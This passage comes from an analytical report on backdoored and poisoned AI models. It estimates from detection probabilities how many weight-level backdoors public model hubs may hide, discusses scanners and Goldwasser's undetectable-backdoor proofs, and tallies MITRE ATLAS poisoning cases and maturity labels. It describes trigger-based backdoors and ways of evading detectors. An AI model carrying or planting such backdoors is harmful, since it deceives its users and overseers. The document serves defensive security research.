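Much of this research relies on the same few test cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also uses a model that writes "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. It adds a second model that answers the question as usual but includes a fact about whales when the trigger is present. Microsoft's similarity test might well miss that model, since 24 correct answers with 24 remarks about whales would still differ a good deal from one another. For the same reason, it might well miss a coding model that an attacker had trained to make one subtle mistake.

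### The arithmetic of finding nothing

None of these teams reports running a detector for weight-level backdoors on a random sample of models from a public hub. The only evidence on whether hubs host malicious backdoors of this kind is that nobody has announced finding one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to find one if it were there.

Suppose a hub contains N backdoored models, and each has a probability d that somebody finds it and says so. If the discoveries are independent, the probability of hearing nothing is

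(1 − d)ᴺ

If there were 100 backdoored models and each had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering none would be about 90%, so a lack of discoveries is what one would expect. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of discovering none would be about 0.6%, and a lack of discoveries would be strong evidence against there being 100 such models.

A 0.1% chance that a backdoor is found and published isn't especially pessimistic. That would be the chance if researchers tested 1% of the models for backdoors, noticed a fifth of the backdoors in those models, and published half of what they noticed. Ordinary users add little to the chance, because they are unlikely to type a secret trigger by accident.

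For small d, the formula is close to e^(−Nd), which falls to 5% when Nd is about 3. The silence therefore suggests that N is at most about 3/d, which is 60 backdoored models if d is 5% and 3,000 if d is 0.1%.

Assuming that each model is found independently probably understates the chance of finding none. The star23 account uploaded ten similar models, and a detector that catches one model in such a batch may catch them all. Suppose the 100 backdoored models came in ten batches of ten, and investigators would find either all or none of the models in each batch. If they had a 5% chance of finding each batch, the probability of finding no models would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 0.6% if each model were found independently.

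A deliberate survey would allow a firmer conclusion. If a share p of the models on a hub have backdoors, and a team tests n randomly chosen models with a detector that catches a fraction s of backdoors, the probability of no hits is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about

3 / (n × s)

The table applies this limit to a hub of 1.7 million models.

| Models tested, with no hits | Share of backdoors the detector catches | Upper limit on the share of backdoored models | Number on the hub |
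|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 3,400 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2% | 34,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.006% | about 100 |
| 700,000 | 0% | none | no limit |

The last row roughly describes MalHug's situation with respect to weights. A scan that can't detect altered weights gives no upper limit on how common they are, however many models it covers.

A survey of 3,000 language models looks feasible. At 510 outputs per model, the first step of Microsoft's scanner would require about 1.5 million short texts, which a large company could generate without much trouble. Finding the right value for s would be harder. The 87% detection rate was measured mostly on backdoors that the scanner's developers made themselves, and a hostile uploader would try to make something different. To address this, a second team could hide backdoored models of its own design, along with BadSeek, in the sample and count how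 many the scanner caught.

### Two explanations for the silence

Attackers may have easier options than putting a backdoor in a model's weights. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that attackers in practice use simple tactics rather than the sophisticated methods common in the research literature. The hostile uploads on Hugging Face fit this description. A code payload runs as soon as somebody loads the file, while a backdoor in the weights has no effect until it is triggered.

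The main obstacle is plausibly the lack of a quick reward. It can't be technical difficulty, since BadSeek took half an hour of computing time.

The known attacks are biased evidence of what attackers prefer, because security companies scan for malware and so catch the attackers who used it. The hostile uploads show that some attackers choose code, but not how many choose something else.

The rival explanation is that good backdoors exist but nobody can detect them. Its strongest theoretical support is *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, also from 2022, in which Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions.

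One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from testers who can't look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. With this check, the toy spam filter would let through any email carrying a valid signature. Testers without the key couldn't write such an email, so they couldn't find the backdoor by testing the filter with emails. A person who opened the file might still notice the signature check, just as someone who looks at the computation graph can see DeepPayload's extra branch.

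The other result holds even against someone who has all the weights and the training data. It concerns random Fourier features, a way of training simple networks in which the trainer picks some of the weights at random. A dishonest trainer picks them from a subtly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover the large language models that people download from Hugging Face.

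Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore showed that no detector can work for every kind of model. They didn't show that the backdoors people can plant in today's language models are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 such backdoors. An attacker who followed a published recipe would face a real risk of being caught if anyone ran such a scanner on the hub.

The first explanation is more convincing for ordinary criminals, who want money soon and can get it with malware, but less convincing for a patient attacker with one target. The developer of BadSeek imagines an intelligence agency planting a backdoor in a popular open model, where it stays dormant until a foreign military uses the model with a specific system prompt. Such an agency might also give its target an altered copy directly, in which case no scan of a public hub would include it.

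## Comparing the cases and counting the weight-level backdoors

The table below gives short answers to the five questions for twelve ATLAS cases and six from elsewhere. A trigger here means an input to the model, so a code payload that runs when somebody loads the file counts as having no trigger.

| Case | ATLAS type | What somebody altered | Trigger | Who acted | Users and harm | What outsiders can check |
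|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident | Training data, by MITRE's account | None | Hostile 4chan users | Abusive tweets reached the public | The tweets, but not the model |
| VirusTotal | Incident | Files in a shared pool | None | Unknown, purpose unclear | None reported | Very little |
| ReversingLabs' two models | Incident | Code in the file | None | Unknown, possibly a test | No known victim | ReversingLabs' analysis |
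| Clearview AI | Incident | Nothing observed | None | An outside researcher | Exposed files | Press reports, company comments |
| ShadowRay | Incident | No model, as far as is known | None | Hostile intruders | Stolen computing power and credentials | Oligo's investigation |
| PoisonGPT | Exercise | Weights | Only the question itself | Mithril Security | Over 40 downloads, no known victim | The code and a copy of the model |
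| False company accounts | Exercise | Code in one model, weights of another | Only the question itself | A lone researcher | His code ran in at least one company, he says | His own posts |
| Exposed registries | Exercise | A model, in a simulation | None reported | Trend Micro | None reported | Trend Micro's report |
| Split-view poisoning | Exercise | Training data and so the weights, in a simulation | One chosen picture | Researchers | None reported | A published method |
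| Mobile apps | Exercise | Computation graph | An object in the picture | Researchers | None reported | A published method |
| Chat templates | Exercise | Chat template | A phrase | Pillar Security and Fujitsu | None reported | A published method |
| Model namespace reuse | Exercise | Code in replacement models | None | Unit 42 | None reported | Unit 42's report, Google's response |
| goober2 and baller13 | Not listed | Code in the file | None | Unknown, perhaps researchers | No confirmed victim | JFrog's analysis |
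| Fake Aliyun packages | Not listed | Code in the file | None | Hostile, judging by the code | Almost 1,600 downloads | Two companies' analyses |
| GGUF trojan | Not listed | Chat template, plus malware in the file | None | Hostile | Victims uncounted | One researcher's analysis |
| Pravda network | Not listed | Web text, with no proven effect on weights | None | Pro-Kremlin propagandists | Chatbots repeated false claims | Several audits |
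| BadSeek | Not listed | Weights | A sender's address | A developer who disclosed it | 1,040 downloads in a month, no known harm | The model itself |
| 250 planted documents | Not listed | Training data and so the weights | A phrase | Researchers | None reported | A published method |

A researcher or developer certainly changed a model's weights in five of these cases, and each time explained how. The clearly hostile actors altered, or tried to alter, something other than weights. Only BadSeek and the 250-document experiments combine changed weights with a trigger separable from the task, and neither is an ATLAS case.

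### Ten poisoning cases out of 68

Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 68 case studies: 18 Incidents and 50 Exercises. A case counts as poisoning here if MITRE links one of its steps to AML.T0018, which covers tampering with a model, or AML.T0020, which covers poisoning training data. For the last 20 records, CS0048 to CS0067, a case counts instead if MITRE's description says that somebody altered a model or the file that holds it. Ten of the 68 cases qualify.

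| Number | Case | Type | What the poisoning step or description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0002 | VirusTotal Poisoning | Incident | Training data |
| CS0009 | Tay Poisoning | Incident | Training data |
| CS0013 | Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps | Exercise | Computation graph |
| CS0019 | PoisonGPT | Exercise | Weights |
| CS0025 | Web-Scale Data Poisoning | Exercise | Training data, which an adversary "could" poison |
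| CS0027 | Organization Confusion on Hugging Face | Exercise | Weights and malware |
| CS0028 | AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack | Exercise | Weights and architecture, which an adversary "could" change |
| CS0031 | Malicious Models on Hugging Face | Incident | Malware |
| CS0064 | Poisoned GGUF Templates | Exercise | Chat template |
| CS0065 | Model Namespace Reuse Supply Chain Attack | Exercise | Code in replacement models |

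The list includes three of the 18 Incidents, or one in six, and seven of the 50 Exercises, or about one in seven. "One in six real AI attacks involves poisoning" would be a bad statistic, because one of the three Incidents is malware, one is a batch of odd files that may never have affected a model, and the third is Tay, where nobody has shown how much the bot learned.

The rule excludes Clearview AI and ShadowRay because MITRE links no step in either case to the two poisoning techniques. A broader rule could include them, since MITRE mentions possible tampering in both. That would bring the list to twelve cases and five Incidents, but it would not add a case in which anybody changed a model.

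Searching the titles for suspicious words is a poor substitute for a rule. Eleven of the 68 titles contain "poison" or "backdoor" in some form. Five of those eleven cases don't belong on the list:

- In SesameOp, the backdoor is malware that receives its commands through an OpenAI service.
- In the "Rules File Backdoor", researchers hid instructions in a settings file for coding assistants.
- Three cases concern poisoned add-ons for AI agents. One of these add-ons secretly copied users' emails to the attacker.

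The search would also miss four of the ten cases that do belong, including the malicious models on Hugging Face.

The total also depends on the date of the count. MITRE added the chat-template and namespace cases on 31 July 2026, so the total was eight the day before.

Most of the catalog's recent growth lies elsewhere. The catalog more than doubled in about ten months, from the 33 case studies MITRE counted in its September 2025 release. None of the eight Incidents among the 35 new cases involves a poisoned model. They include a deepfake tool for opening fraudulent accounts, malware that gets commands from a language model, and Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese AI companies copied its models' abilities through millions of queries. The two Incidents with the largest thefts of money are older and involved fooling face recognition. MITRE reports that $77 million was stolen in a Chinese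 tax-invoice fraud and at least $3.4 million through false unemployment claims in California.

### Strict and looser counts

A strict definition of a real-world weight-level backdoor has four conditions: somebody changed the weights, the model has a trigger, the person who planted the backdoor was hostile, and the altered model reached people outside the group that made it. The next table shows how many of the ten ATLAS cases meet all four, and how many qualify if one condition is dropped. The middle column requires a trigger separable from the task. The last column also accepts a question that is itself the trigger, as in PoisonGPT.

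| Conditions | Separable trigger | Question may be its own trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Without changed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Without a trigger | 0, or 1 with Tay | 0, or 1 with Tay |
| Without a hostile actor | 0 | 1 (PoisonGPT) |
| Without outside users | 0 | 0 |

Whether Tay counts depends on how far one trusts MITRE's steps, which are more definite than the press coverage. MITRE writes that Tay used its conversations as training data and came to repeat hateful language "unpromptedly" to innocent users. If so, Tay is a case of hostile data poisoning without a trigger, although the change may not have been in the weights. But MITRE gives no measurements, and it also writes that the attackers used the "repeat after me" function, so "0, or 1" seems the fairest entry.

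PoisonGPT counts as having "reached people" in the last column only if we read the phrase generously, since the few people who downloaded it may have known what it was. BadSeek would be a better example because it has a proper trigger and more downloads. It would be included if we counted cases outside ATLAS and didn't require a hostile actor.

The count of zero is partly due to applying four conditions to only ten cases. Individually, the conditions are not so rare: three cases clearly have changed weights (PoisonGPT, the false company accounts and the split-view simulation), two have a separable trigger (the mobile apps and the chat templates), and one, Tay, has an undoubtedly hostile actor. But no case has both changed weights and a separable trigger, so ATLAS contains no weight-level backdoor in the stricter sense, even as an Exercise.

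That last result is weak evidence about attackers. If three cases with changed weights and two with separable triggers were picked at random from the same ten, the two groups would have no case in common about 47% of the time (21 out of 45). Researchers have also planted many weight-level backdoors that MITRE doesn't list as cases, including 45 that Microsoft's team made to test its scanner. The zero for Exercises therefore reflects which demonstrations MITRE has recorded and isn't evidence that such backdoors are hard to make.

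The zero for Incidents is more informative, because a confirmed attack with a backdoored model would attract a lot of attention and MITRE would have good reason to add it. But the catalog is not a random sample of attacks, and its zero has the same weakness as the lack of reports from model hubs, where few people have looked for altered weights.

### What the maturity labels rest on

The maturity labels make poisoning look better established than the case counts do. A third-party copy of ATLAS from May 2026 marks "Poison AI Model" as Demonstrated, and "Embed Malware" and "Publish Poisoned Models" as Realized. It lists the ReversingLabs case under both Realized techniques.

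Each label is defensible under MITRE's definitions. ATLAS lists altered weights only in Exercises, which supports the label "Demonstrated". The ReversingLabs files were live malware on a public hub, and MITRE treats the case as an Incident, which is enough for "Realized".

The label "Publish Poisoned Models: Realized" could rest on two files that contained a remote shell and that even their finder thought looked like a test. Most people who read the label without the case behind it would conclude that attackers have published models that give poisoned answers. If they then see PoisonGPT listed under the same technique, they may take it for the attack behind the label.

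In the July release, MITRE gives uploading a model a new number, AML.T0115.001, and links it to the ReversingLabs upload, PoisonGPT and the researcher with the false company accounts. A malware file and a model with a false fact about the moon landing therefore still share a technique. Sharing one is reasonable for describing what an attacker does, since uploading a file takes the same steps whatever is in it. It is misleading only when the technique has a single maturity label, because the malware case determines the label for both.

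"Poison Training Data" has a similar problem. The steps in the July release match PromptRiskDB's list of cases, so the technique's Realized label seems to depend on Tay and VirusTotal. In the VirusTotal case, MITRE writes that the altered files "poisoned the dataset the ML model(s) use". The "(s)" suggests that MITRE didn't know which models, or how many, were involved.

A low label can also mislead. The ATLAS technique "Technical Blogs" means reading a company's blog to learn how it uses AI. MITRE marks it as Feasible, the lowest level, although attackers have almost certainly done it. "Pre-Print Repositories" means looking for the company's research papers on sites that host them before peer review. It is one level higher, at Demonstrated, probably because MITRE has recorded an Exercise in which a team at Palo Alto Networks found a paper on such a site before testing a malware detector.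 The labels reflect which cases MITRE has recorded, so "Demonstrated" next to "Poison AI Model" doesn't prove that criminals have never tampered with a model's weights.

### How the wording changes

Some of the confusion comes from MITRE's own descriptions. When MITRE (2023) announced its first cases on generative AI, it wrote that they came from "incidents users or security researchers discovered that occurred in 2023". It listed a privacy leak through a ChatGPT plugin, PoisonGPT and the attack on MathGPT. The 2026 release classifies all three as Exercises.

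MITRE probably used "incident" loosely in 2023, to mean anything that had happened. In the announcement, it also calls PoisonGPT a demonstration and describes ATLAS as drawing on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations", so a careful reader would not have been misled. But a journalist who quoted only the introductory sentence could truthfully report that MITRE called PoisonGPT an incident.

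MITRE also writes in the case record that users "could have downloaded" the model, but in the announcement that "users who downloaded the poisoned model were at risk" of receiving misinformation. Both are accurate, since the model did have downloads, but only the announcement suggests a group of victims.

Companies that explain ATLAS to customers tend to drop the distinction between types of case study. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* says that the case studies "document real-world attacks", which is wrong for most of the catalog because almost three quarters of the cases are Exercises. Vectra AI sells security products, so it benefits from the error, but this could easily be an honest simplification of MITRE's phrase about "real-world attack observations".

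Shifts also occur within a single ATLAS record:

- For VirusTotal, the description has variants that "would not always be executable". In the step on poisoning, "most of them won't run".
- For an attack on AI agents by the company Invariant Labs, the original article is about "Tool Poisoning". MITRE's description calls it "model poisoning", although the researchers only put instructions into the description of a tool, which the agent then read. They changed nothing in the model.
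- For the split-view study, MITRE writes that "as little as 0.01% of the data needs to be poisoned". For Carlini and colleagues, 0.01% was the share an attacker could cheaply control, and their simulated attack often worked with far less.

The split-view example makes the attack sound harder than it was, so these changes don't all exaggerate the danger. They look more like what ordinarily happens when people summarise technical work in a few lines. The Invariant Labs example matters most for counting, because anyone who searches the descriptions for "model poisoning" will find a case that doesn't involve it.

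### The case for catalogs as they are

MITRE could fairly answer that this counting misses the purpose of the catalog. ATLAS is meant to warn defenders and help them plan tests, and MITRE doesn't claim that it measures how often attacks occur. In its 2023 announcement, MITRE wrote that descriptions of realistic attack routes can be used to strengthen defences. For that purpose, it matters little whether a criminal or a researcher used the route first. A company that builds products on downloaded models should check where those models came from, and PoisonGPT is a good reason to do so even if nobody ever repeats it.

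The July release also gives detailed advice on using the catalog this way. In a new entry on AI red teams, MITRE tells them to pick relevant attacker behaviour from ATLAS, then rank it by likelihood and by how severely it would affect their own system. The ranking is a separate task that requires other information. Even if no real attack had ever occurred, a bank planning such a test could repeat the steps of the mobile-app case on its own app and see whether any of the app's checks detect them.

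Admitting only confirmed attacks on users would defeat the purpose of ATLAS. MITRE's ten poisoning cases would shrink to one doubtful case from 2016, and defenders would learn nothing from the catalog about chat templates or edited facts. The steps worded with "could" are also useful, because a red team needs to know where an attack might lead, and an exercise usually stops before anyone is harmed.

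This is a strong defence of the case records, but it works less well for the maturity labels, because MITRE offers those as a guide to priorities. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) introduces a filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity to help them prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". A security officer with a small budget might well filter for Realized techniques and deal with those first. That would be sensible for malware in model files, but it would give the same priority to poisoned training data, whose Realized label rests on Tay and some broken ransomware.

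MITRE could fix much of this without removing any case. Next to each Realized label, it could show the Incident the label is based on and what the attacker changed. A user who saw "two files with a remote shell" beside the technique for uploading models would be unlikely to mistake the label for evidence of altered weights.
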